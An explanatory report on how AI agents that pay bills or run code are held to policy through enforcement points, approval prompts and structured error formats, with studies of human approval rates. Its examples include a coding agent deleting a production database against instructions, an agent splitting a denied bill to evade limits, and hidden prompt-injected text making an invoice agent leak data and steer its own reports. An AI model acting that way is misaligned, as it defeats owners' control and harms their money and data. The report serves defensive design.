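# Machine-readable errors and policy enforcement for software that acts on user accounts

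## From a person reading a dialog to a program making a call

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a calendar, a mail server or a payment service. Its owner is the person or organisation whose account it acts on. Until recently, owners did these things themselves. To make a payment, a program showed the amount and the payee in a dialog box and did nothing until somebody pressed "confirm". An agent can make the same payment with nobody at the screen. Policy enforcement and machine-readable errors can take over much of what the dialog did. Policy enforcement is a check, outside the AI model, that stops a forbidden action before it takes effect. Machine-readable errors are failure reports with fixed fields, which let a program work out what went wrong without interpreting prose.

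These agents already pay business invoices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), the payments company Billtrust verifies an agent from BILL, another payments company, before admitting it to a supplier's portal, while agents from a third, Melio, work through suppliers' existing billing systems. Demand is modest so far. The article cites a survey of 2,474 smaller firms, in which 31% would like their bank or other financial institution to offer AI that tracks spending and bills, and 21% would like such AI to make the payments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International goes further by offering businesses an account that agents can use to move money under set permissions.

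Large American banks have moved the other way. In one week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents cannot move customers' money, although authorised connectors may still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab blocks Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. Bank of America will keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorised, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

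### How a tool call reaches an account

An AI model can act on an account only through the ordinary software around it, often called the harness or runtime, which turns the model's output into requests to other systems. A tool call is one such request, sent by an agent to a service as a structured message with a named operation and arguments. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, gives tool calls a common form.

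Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, a server (the program that offers access to a service) publishes a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language, and a schema that fixes which arguments the tool takes. The model selects a tool and fills in the arguments. The client, which is the program on the agent's side, sends the call; the server validates it and carries it out; and the result travels back through the client to the model, which then chooses its next action. Without its housekeeping fields, a call to pay an electricity bill might look like this:

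```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_bill",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "electricity-company",
      "amount": 80,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "invoice": "2026-11"
    }
  }
}
```

The model doesn't need a bank password to produce a tool call. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from Auth0, which sells identity software, argues for keeping credentials away from the model. The model produces tool calls, and the runtime decides whether to permit them, obtains short-lived credentials and makes the real request. Many systems in use instead put keys in the tools' own configuration, where the model may be able to reach them.

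The missing dialog matters most for writes, which are tool calls that change something outside the agent, for example by making a payment, deleting data or sending a message, rather than only looking something up. The protocol recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call and that applications should present confirmation prompts, but it prescribes no particular way for people to interact with the tools. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client that never asks for confirmation can still conform.

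### What the dialog did

Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, defines a confirmation as a dialog box that asks whether the user wants to proceed with an action they have just started. When the action is a payment, the dialog box shows the owner what is about to happen, obtains their consent, gives them a last chance to catch a mistake, and leaves a record of who agreed.

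Under *Article 97 Authentication*, part of the EU's payment services directive, a bank or other payment provider must apply strong authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment, and for remote payments it must link that authentication to a specific amount and payee. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details. Strong authentication combines at least two kinds of proof, drawn from something the payer knows, has or is, and produces a code. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code is valid only for that amount and payee, becomes void if either changes, and can be accepted only once. The EU Council formally adopted a successor package on 29 October 2026, but the measures in the new regulation apply only 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so the 2018 rules still apply.

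All of this assumes that one person at a screen learns the amount, agrees to it, might notice a wrong digit, and appears in the log afterwards. When a program makes the call, a single person no longer fills all four roles.

When an agent operates a bank's web page, a dialog may still pop up, but the agent reads it and clicks, and the owner learns nothing. The information in the dialog therefore has to go into the arguments of the tool call, so that a check can compare it with rules, and into a message to the owner, sent before the payment if approval is necessary and otherwise afterwards. That message should describe the specific action, and Auth0 contrasts a generic request to approve access to billing with one that gives the refund amount of $2,000, the customer and the order number.

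The owner now consents to a class of payments in advance, perhaps months before any of them falls due. That consent has to be expressed as policy, meaning rules that define which actions an agent may take, on what, and under which conditions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, uses "policy" only for specified requirements that a machine can enforce. Under this definition, a privacy statute is not policy until someone has broken it down into such requirements, and neither is an owner's general wish that the agent be careful with money. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that payment firms must also work out how to verify that an agent is legitimate and whether they can ensure that its payments match the payer's instructions.

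Catching mistakes is harder to hand over to a program, because a person reading a dialog knows things that no form contains, such as that the electricity bill has never come to 800 euros. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a customer who asks for a new shipping address on account 123. The agent works from a support ticket with a typo in it and updates account 132. The customer database reports success, since the request was valid and the agent had permission to make it. Jones proposes a policy service that, before each call runs, compares it with the change the user approved. Such a service would stop the update to account 132, and a ceiling on payments would stop an 800-euro electricity bill. Neither would catch an 80-euro bill that the electricity company had sent to the wrong household. The account owner might have missed it too. Microsoft warned designers that users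 dismiss routine confirmations as fast as they can, often without reading them.

A click in a bank's own app leaves a log entry that points to a person. If an agent uses the owner's login, the entry still points to the owner, whether the owner or the agent chose the payment. Auth0 gives the example of a support agent with broad billing permission that refunds $10,000 on request and leaves the same record as any legitimate refund. In *The Agent Access Model*, a security design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that a model's own report of its actions cannot be the sole evidence, because an attacker who plants text to steer those actions can steer the report in the same way. The record has to come from the components that checked and executed the call.

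### Where the rules take effect

Consent expressed as policy does little unless something enforces it. An enforcement point is the part of the system that allows or blocks a tool call according to policy. In the traditional security design that Baracaldo recommends carrying over to agents, the enforcement point intercepts each request and sends it to a separate decision component, which looks up the relevant rules and returns a grant or a refusal. The owner can then change the rules without anyone rewriting the agent.

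A simpler approach is to write the rules into the prompt, the text instructions that the model receives, and rely on the model to follow them. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Such instructions help a model form sensible plans, and she doesn't object to using them for that. But they don't guarantee compliance, because models make random errors and hostile text in a document or web page can override the prompt. Silverlock reaches the same conclusion and places enforcement at the points where tool calls and network traffic pass.

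### One household, one payment

Consider a household whose owner has given its bills to an agent under the following policy:

- The agent may pay only payees on a list that the owner has drawn up.
- A payment of up to 100 euros runs on its own.
- A payment above 100 and up to 500 euros waits for the owner.
- The enforcement point refuses any payment above 500 euros.
- Payments that run on their own may total at most 150 euros in any 24 hours.

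The last rule is there because small payments add up. Without it, a faulty or manipulated agent could send 100 euros ten times in an hour, and every payment would pass.

Banks have worked with similar rules for years. Under the European Commission's regulation, a provider may skip strong authentication for payees on a trusted list created by the payer, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. It may also skip it for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as the previous ones since the last strong authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. Creating or changing the trusted list always requires strong authentication. The household's limits are more generous. An 80-euro payment exceeds the limit for the low-value exemption, so the bank would have to rely on the trusted list, the recurring series, or another exemption, such as the one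 for payments that its own risk analysis rates as low risk. The bank may still require strong authentication, since the regulation makes these exemptions optional.

An electricity bill for 80 euros arrives on a day when the agent has already paid 40 euros for the telephone. The agent reads the bill, and the model proposes the `pay_bill` call. Before any money moves, the enforcement point intercepts the call and checks it against the policy. The electricity company is on the list, 80 euros is below the 100-euro limit, and the day's total would be 120 euros, which is within the 150 allowed, so the call may go ahead. The agent could not pay a second 80-euro bill that evening on its own, because the total would reach 200 euros.

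The payment sent to the bank must be the one that passed the check. In Silverlock's design, the software freezes the complete request, including the recipient, before the decision and then executes that same request. This prevents anything from swapping the payee between approval and payment, as the voided code does for a person using a banking app. The server submits the payment with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank execute a write at most once, however many times the request arrives. The bank replies with a payment reference, which the agent receives as the result of the tool call, and the agent marks the bill as paid.

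The system then saves a record of the call, the owner it ran for, the decision, the outcome and the bank's reference. AAIF's Jones would add the policy version that applied. If the owner raises the limit to 200 euros next month, anyone reviewing this payment later will need to know that the limit was 100 euros when it was made.

### Four other ways it can end

Not every payment runs to completion like this one. Apart from normal completion, the agent can meet four results.

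| Result | Meaning | In the household | Has money moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A technical failure in an action that policy permits | The connection drops before the 80-euro payment leaves | No |
| Denial | A refusal because policy forbids the action | A 600-euro bill, or a bill from an unlisted payee | No |
| Pending approval | The enforcement point holds the action until the owner accepts or rejects it | A 220-euro boiler repair | Not yet |
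| Unknown outcome | After a timeout or server error, the caller cannot tell whether the write took effect | The 80-euro payment goes out and no answer comes back | Perhaps |

A person who runs into any of these reads the message, checks the bank statement or calls someone. A program follows whichever branch its input selects, and the right branch differs from case to case. The agent can resend a payment after a fault, but resending it after a denial is useless at best, and an agent that treats the denial as an obstacle may look for a way around it. For example, it could split the 600-euro bill into two payments of 300 euros, each of which the amount limits alone would hold for the owner rather than deny.

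Pending approval causes trouble for any program that recognises only success and failure. If the agent treats the held boiler payment as a failure and submits it again, the owner finds two requests for 220 euros and may approve both. If it treats the payment as a success, it reports the bill as paid while the heating engineer waits for the money. When the outcome is unknown, resending the 80 euros as a new payment may pay the electricity company twice, and marking the bill as paid may leave it unpaid until the reminder comes. The agent has to ask the bank what happened or resend the payment with the same idempotency key.

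Current tool interfaces only partly draw these distinctions. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, which a model can often use to correct itself. Tool execution errors include failures of the underlying service, invalid arguments and breaches of business rules, and all of them carry the same flag, `isError: true`. In the specification's example, a sentence of explanation accompanies the flag. An agent may therefore have only the wording to distinguish a fault from a denial. A server that needs more input before it can finish can return a separate result type, `input_required`, which a developer could use to ask for the owner's approval. When the outcome is unknown, the client may time out without receiving any message. Baracaldo wants the field to agree on common error codes, like the 404 that web servers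 return for a missing page.

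## What people catch when asked to approve actions

The household's policy holds a 220-euro boiler repair until the owner accepts it, on the assumption that the owner will notice if something is wrong. Many agent products rely on the same assumption far more often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions as they come up. Much of the evidence on how well people judge these requests comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A coding agent asks for approval through a permission prompt, which shows the proposed command and pauses the agent until the user answers yes or no.

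### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested whether people would approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

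The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier allows or blocks each tool call in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, testers refused 6, or about 5%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read, so some of the decline may come from having more quick clickers in the later group.

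Anthropic was judging its own product in the article announcing it as a new default, so a poor score for people helped its case. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a little favourable rounding to explain. A bigger problem is that the testers had nothing of value at risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command may have correctly reasoned that it would do no real harm, and might refuse the same command on a machine that held their own work. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

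People performed much better in two smaller experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 people without a software background to approve or deny each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional short prompt stopped 45% of the violations.

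The test conditions explain at least part of the difference. Bad requests made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw and half of what the volunteers saw, so anyone paying attention soon learned to expect them. Both groups also had no task other than judging requests, and they made only 18 and 12 decisions respectively. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work and saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones. That is closer to daily use, where most requests are harmless and the user wants to get the job done.

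Even in Yan's favourable conditions, participants caught some actions much more often than others. Only 7 of the 34 participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport. The call sounds helpful, which may be why so few people questioned whether anyone had requested it.

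### Approvals in daily use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts on their own projects. The company takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees. A careful person reviewing similar calls could therefore approve well over 97% without missing anything.

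Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gives them, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

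To compare actual harm, the company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live production database counted as a 7. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level the company tested.

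These figures can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate, because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which could explain their higher rate of harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. If it flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, their rate of serious harm would look lower even if the number of harmful sessions were the same. The comparison does suggest that manual approval doesn't reliably prevent serious mistakes, since the harmful actions in the manual sessions happened despite it.

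The engineering post is more reserved about replacing a careful reviewer. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also notes that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands run, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks through hidden instructions.

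### Too many prompts

People were ignoring permission requests long before agents began to make them. Hossain and colleagues trace this finding to 2010 work by Böhme and Köpsell, which showed that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. A year later, Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. Repetition makes the problem worse through habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps appearing.

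Agents produce far more approval requests than installing an app did. Wang and colleagues point out that a single job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts. Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they handle these prompts, and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported.

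One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. A third described dropping review almost entirely when a deadline was three hours away.

The practitioners say they adjust their attention to the risk. In the survey, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. In Anthropic's experiment, however, only about one tester in seven refused the command, though it was clearly dangerous. Habituation would do little harm if people reliably stopped at serious requests, but this result gives little reason to think they do.

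Being careful elsewhere does not seem to protect people either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than other developers. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, though the survey can't confirm that. Still, it found no sign that knowing about the danger is enough to make people read what they approve.

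Some users turn the prompts off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that had damaged, lost or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to such harm. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval, where users had let the agent run unchecked rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection cannot show how often automatic approval ends badly. It does show that too many trivial requests can lead users to stop checking dangerous ones as well.

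As users gain experience, they may move from approving each action to watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws this conclusion from the use of Claude Code. Newer users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same progression, the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent rises from 5% to around 9%. This approach suits programming, where a user can often reverse a bad edit, but it suits payments less well. An owner who sees the agent pay a fraudulent bill can stop the next payment, but only after the first has been sent.

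### Commands that hide their effects

Even users who read every prompt can miss a harmful action if the prompt leaves out the information they need to judge it. Zhong and colleagues found this problem in 31 of the file-damage reports. Their simplest example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. Approving it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains, and the prompt shows none of that code.

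A long command can be just as hard to judge. In another of their examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex responds with a script that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result, all in a few dense lines. It also offers to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, the command that makes the edit. A user who accepts lets Codex change files in general this way without asking, though they only wanted to replace one word.

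Sometimes a person can't tell whether to approve an action even when the command is complete and readable. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary. The person would have to see the earlier steps to know that the file contains the rows the user said not to send.

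Their experiment used requests of this kind and simpler ones in which the action itself broke the rules. Each of four groups of 20 people saw the requests in a different form.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
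| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more information, and most of the improvement came before the information was reorganised. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence works better than showing the log. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range for the difference ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. Reviewers also rejected slightly more legitimate requests as the information increased.

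Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 decisions would take nearly half an hour, and these volunteers made only 12. Someone who gets dozens of detailed requests a day may go back to skimming them, so informative prompts also need to be rare. Even with the best version in the experiment, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A bill payment is easier to judge than a shell script, because the payee and the amount describe most of its effect. For the boiler repair, the approval request would show the owner a payment of 220 euros to a named heating engineer. But the owner would need to see the invoice to notice that the engineer had charged for a visit that never took place.

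### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe the overall direction of the work, so users have more reason to read them and more to disagree with. But the 39% includes objections of every kind. Many users may have wanted a different technical approach, and rejecting a plan for that reason doesn't show whether they would have spotted a dangerous step.

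In an earlier experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in planning and execution. Participation helped to fix imperfect plans and execution errors, but in some tasks the users' changes made the plan worse. Nor did taking part help people judge when to trust the result. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Today's models make fewer planning mistakes but write more convincing plans, so the remaining errors may be harder to see.

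Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. The invoice agent could have shown its user a good plan, because it encountered the hidden instructions only after it had started work. Catching that deviation requires checking the actions themselves, and the experiments give little reason to rely on a person who has already approved many actions that day.

Frequent small approvals are thus a weak check, though how weak depends on the number of requests, what they show and what the reviewer has at stake. Reviewers object more often when they review whole plans, but it is not known how many of those objections prevent harm. This is a reason to send the household's owner few requests. Under the present policy, the telephone and electricity bills are paid without a prompt, so the request to pay for the boiler repair stands out. If the owner lowered the limit for automatic payments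 from 100 euros to 10, that request would arrive among many ordinary bills, and the owner would be more likely to approve it without reading it.

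## What a machine-readable error has to say

When the household's agent pays the telephone bill on its own and the payment fails, nobody reads the error message. The agent's software has to decide from that message whether to retry the payment, do nothing or call the owner. A sentence written for a person is a poor basis for that decision, because the wording can change at any time and a program may misread it. Structured errors avoid this problem by using fixed fields, and web services have had a standard for them since 2016.

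### The standard fields for web errors

A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code, such as 403 for a refusal. The code alone doesn't show why the server refused or what would help. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023), usually called RFC 9457, defines a small set of fields that can accompany the code. It replaces the 2016 version and is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. In its main example, a shop's server refuses a purchase because the item costs 50 and the customer's balance is 30.

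| Field | What it holds | In the shop's reply |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | An address that identifies the kind of problem | An address ending in `out-of-credit` |
| `title` | A short summary of that kind of problem, for people | "You do not have enough credit." |
| `status` | A copy of the HTTP status code | Left out, since the reply itself carries 403 |
| `detail` | An explanation of this particular occurrence, for people | A sentence giving the balance and the price |
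| `instance` | An identifier for this occurrence, useful in support and logs | A path to one message on the account |
| Extension fields | Anything else that this kind of problem needs | `balance`, with the value 30, and a list of accounts to top up |

The number 30 appears in both the `detail` sentence and the `balance` field of this reply. Nottingham and colleagues state that programs should not parse `detail` for information and should use extension fields instead. A program that searched the sentence for a number might pick up the price, and it would break when somebody reworded the text or the server replied in German. A program must use `type` to identify the kind of problem. If that field is missing, the error adds nothing to the meaning of the status code.

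An extension field can also hold a pointer, such as `#/age`, to the value in the request that needs correcting. Clients must ignore any extension they don't recognise, so that a service can add fields later without breaking older clients.

RFC 9457 doesn't define a field for whether to retry or who has to act. A service can send the existing `Retry-After` header, which gives a delay, but it has to define its own fields for the rest. *Async Job Problem Details* (2026), a draft proposal for long-running tasks, says that every service therefore creates its own extensions and that monitoring tools can't read them all. An agent could find the `type` field in an error from any bank that follows the standard and still have no way to tell whether it may send the payment again.

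### Retries, delays and who has to act

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and answers on a site's behalf when it blocks a request or can't reach the site. Until March 2026, programs that ran into one of these errors usually received a web page designed for a browser. Cloudflare now sends a structured version to any program that asks for JSON or Markdown, a plain-text format. For error 1015, which means that a client has sent too many requests, the fields that matter most to a program are these:

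```json
{
  "status": 429,
  "error_category": "rate_limit",
  "retryable": true,
  "retry_after": 30,
  "owner_action_required": false
}
```

The client should wait at least 30 seconds before retrying, and nobody needs to repair anything. In Cloudflare's format, "owner" means the website's operator, so an agent that read `owner_action_required` as referring to its own user would alert the wrong person.

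Cloudflare sorted the errors covered at launch into ten categories, each with its own advice. Only `rate_limit` calls for waiting and trying again. The client has to change its encryption settings or its request before retrying after a `tls` or `unsupported` error. An `access_denied` or `legal` error means the block is intentional, so the client should not retry. The remaining categories, `dns`, `config`, `worker`, `rewrite` and `snippet`, cover faults in the site's setup that its operator usually has to fix. However, Cloudflare's later reference page, *Error responses*, lists two retryable errors under `config` and one under `snippet`, so a client should check `retryable` rather than rely on the category.

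The structured version is also much smaller. Cloudflare measured the web page for error 1015 at 14,252 tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process and that providers usually charge for. The JSON version takes 256 tokens and the Markdown version 221, a reduction of more than 98%. Cloudflare designed the format and measured only one error, but the comparison is simple enough to trust. Most payment agents would save less, because a bank's programming interface is unlikely to respond with a web page.

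Agents don't always receive the short version. A client that accepts any format still gets the web page, and a site with a custom error page may send that page to every client. In April 2026, Cloudflare extended the format to ten server-error codes, but only for errors that its own network generates. If a bank that uses Cloudflare's network rejects a payment, Cloudflare passes the bank's error through unchanged.

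The `retryable` field means that a failure should clear up, but it doesn't establish that repeating a write is harmless. Cloudflare marks two of those server errors, 522 and 504, as retryable after 120 seconds. Error 522 means that Cloudflare could not open a connection to the site's server, which implies that a payment request never reached the bank. Error 504 normally means that a server in the middle gave up waiting for a reply, so the bank may have received the request and paid.

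Error 522 causes another difficulty because it also has `owner_action_required` set to true. According to the accompanying text, the client should wait and retry, and the operator should check the server if the problem persists. The sample client in Cloudflare's launch post tests `retryable` first, so it would never reach the branch that reports the problem. A client that reads both fields also needs a maximum number of attempts, after which it stops retrying and alerts someone.

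### Six questions about a failure

An error can be easy for software to detect without indicating what the software can safely do next. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) divides the abilities to detect an error and respond safely into six yes-or-no questions, and applies them to 21 failures from ten Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Mehan scored each failure twice, first using only typed fields, such as flags and numeric codes, and ignoring all text, then adding whatever a reader could learn from the text.

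| Question | "Yes" means that software can | Typed fields only | Text included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it fail? | Tell the failure from a success | 18 | 21 |
| What broad response fits? | Choose between fixing the request, logging in, waiting, using another tool and stopping | 8 | 19 |
| What was the cause? | Tell an unknown tool from, say, a bad value or a rate limit | 0 | 19 |
| What must change? | Identify the tool, argument, credential or service at fault | 0 | 18 |
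| Can the repair be executed? | Carry it out without guessing a value or looking anything up | 0 | 0 |
| Is repeating safe? | Find the delay, the side effects so far and whether an unchanged repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

The questions are independent. For example, a rate-limit error might specify how long to wait but not include a corrected request, because the original request needed no correction.

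Typed fields didn't reveal three of the failures, because the responses described an error in their text but had no error flag. Another eight failures carried the code -32602, for invalid parameters. The code showed that the request needed fixing, but it couldn't identify the cause by itself, since five were calls to tools that don't exist and three had bad arguments.

The sample is small, and Mehan scored it alone. To avoid disrupting other people's servers, Mehan provoked failures in harmless ways, mainly by calling nonexistent tools and sending values of the wrong type. The audit therefore doesn't cover rate limits, timeouts or writes that stopped halfway, the failures where it matters most whether a retry is safe. Servers might describe those failures well in their text, but this audit couldn't show that. The four zeros for typed fields are more reliable, because the protocol has no standard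 fields for that information in a tool failure. The servers ran protocol versions from 2025, but the July 2026 revision doesn't add such fields either.

### What MCP leaves to the server

In the current revision of the Model Context Protocol, a failed tool call can return a field called `structuredContent` along with the error flag and text. This field can hold any JSON value, so a server could put a complete structured error there. However, the specification doesn't define a format for that error, so a client written to interpret one server's errors may not be able to interpret another's.

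Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for programmers who use its TypeScript toolkit, tells them to put the recovery hint in the error text because the model has nothing else to work with. The toolkit also turns a crash inside a tool into the same kind of result as a deliberate error message, and skips its usual check of structured output when a call fails. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted proposal, explains that when bad arguments caused protocol errors, the client intercepted the message and it never reached the model. The proposal describes a coding assistant that tried to book flights for a past date and sent the same request three times without any information about what was wrong.

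A text error message can help a model correct a date, but it is less suitable for stopping a payment, because the software around the model must detect a refusal even when the model has misread it.

Several proposals would add structure. Mehan points to an open request, filed in July 2026, for a standard error object, and to SERF, a design with categories, retry rules and an ordered list of actions. AdCP, a protocol for advertising, already sends its own error object through `structuredContent`. None of these is part of the MCP standard. Mehan also examined 12 places where server code builds error results, and all of them relied on text. Five put JSON inside the text, which a program can read only if it was written for that server's private format.

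### Suggested next steps

Advice in an error message is useful only if the caller can follow it. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) used AI agents to classify 3,001 error messages in the code of 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 include advice on what to do next, and half of that advice depends on something the server can't detect, such as whether the caller can open a terminal.

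For credential errors, 62 of 67 suggestions require a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. A programmer can do all of these, but many agents can only call tools. In 12 of those cases, the server had a tool that could have fixed the problem, but the message didn't mention it. For rate limits, 20 of 30 suggestions are to wait and retry, and none names the call to repeat. Xu and Wu recommend naming one of the server's own tools, since every caller can use those. In Xu and Wu's tests, agents recovered far more often when the message did so.

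In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) go further by having the service return the exact values for the next request, along with an action from a fixed list, such as replacing an ingredient in a recipe. This is most useful when the agent can't guess the rule, such as which brands of flour a service accepts as safe for people with coeliac disease. But in one recipe-scaling task, agents sometimes applied a suggested amount to the wrong ingredient, and did slightly worse than with a plain explanation. Canedo and Chethan also propose a marker for requests that can't be repaired, so that a service doesn't invent a fix, but they didn't test it.

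The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for software that shops on someone's behalf, already uses some errors that indicate who has to act. Its *Checkout Capability* gives each error one of four severities. The software can fix a `recoverable` error itself, such as a badly formatted phone number. `requires_buyer_input` means the shop needs information it can only collect directly from the buyer. `requires_buyer_review` means the order is complete but the buyer has to authorise it, for example because it costs more than $500. `unrecoverable` means there is no checkout to repair, so the software has to start again or hand over to the buyer.

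One checkout can produce several errors at once, and UCP returns them as a list. The software fixes what it can, such as the phone number, before it involves the buyer. RFC 9457 instead recommends returning only the most relevant or urgent problem when several have different types. A 600-euro bill from an unlisted payee breaks two of the household's rules. If the error reported only the unlisted payee, the owner might add the payee to the list and then find that the agent still can't pay the bill.

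### When a repair changes the task

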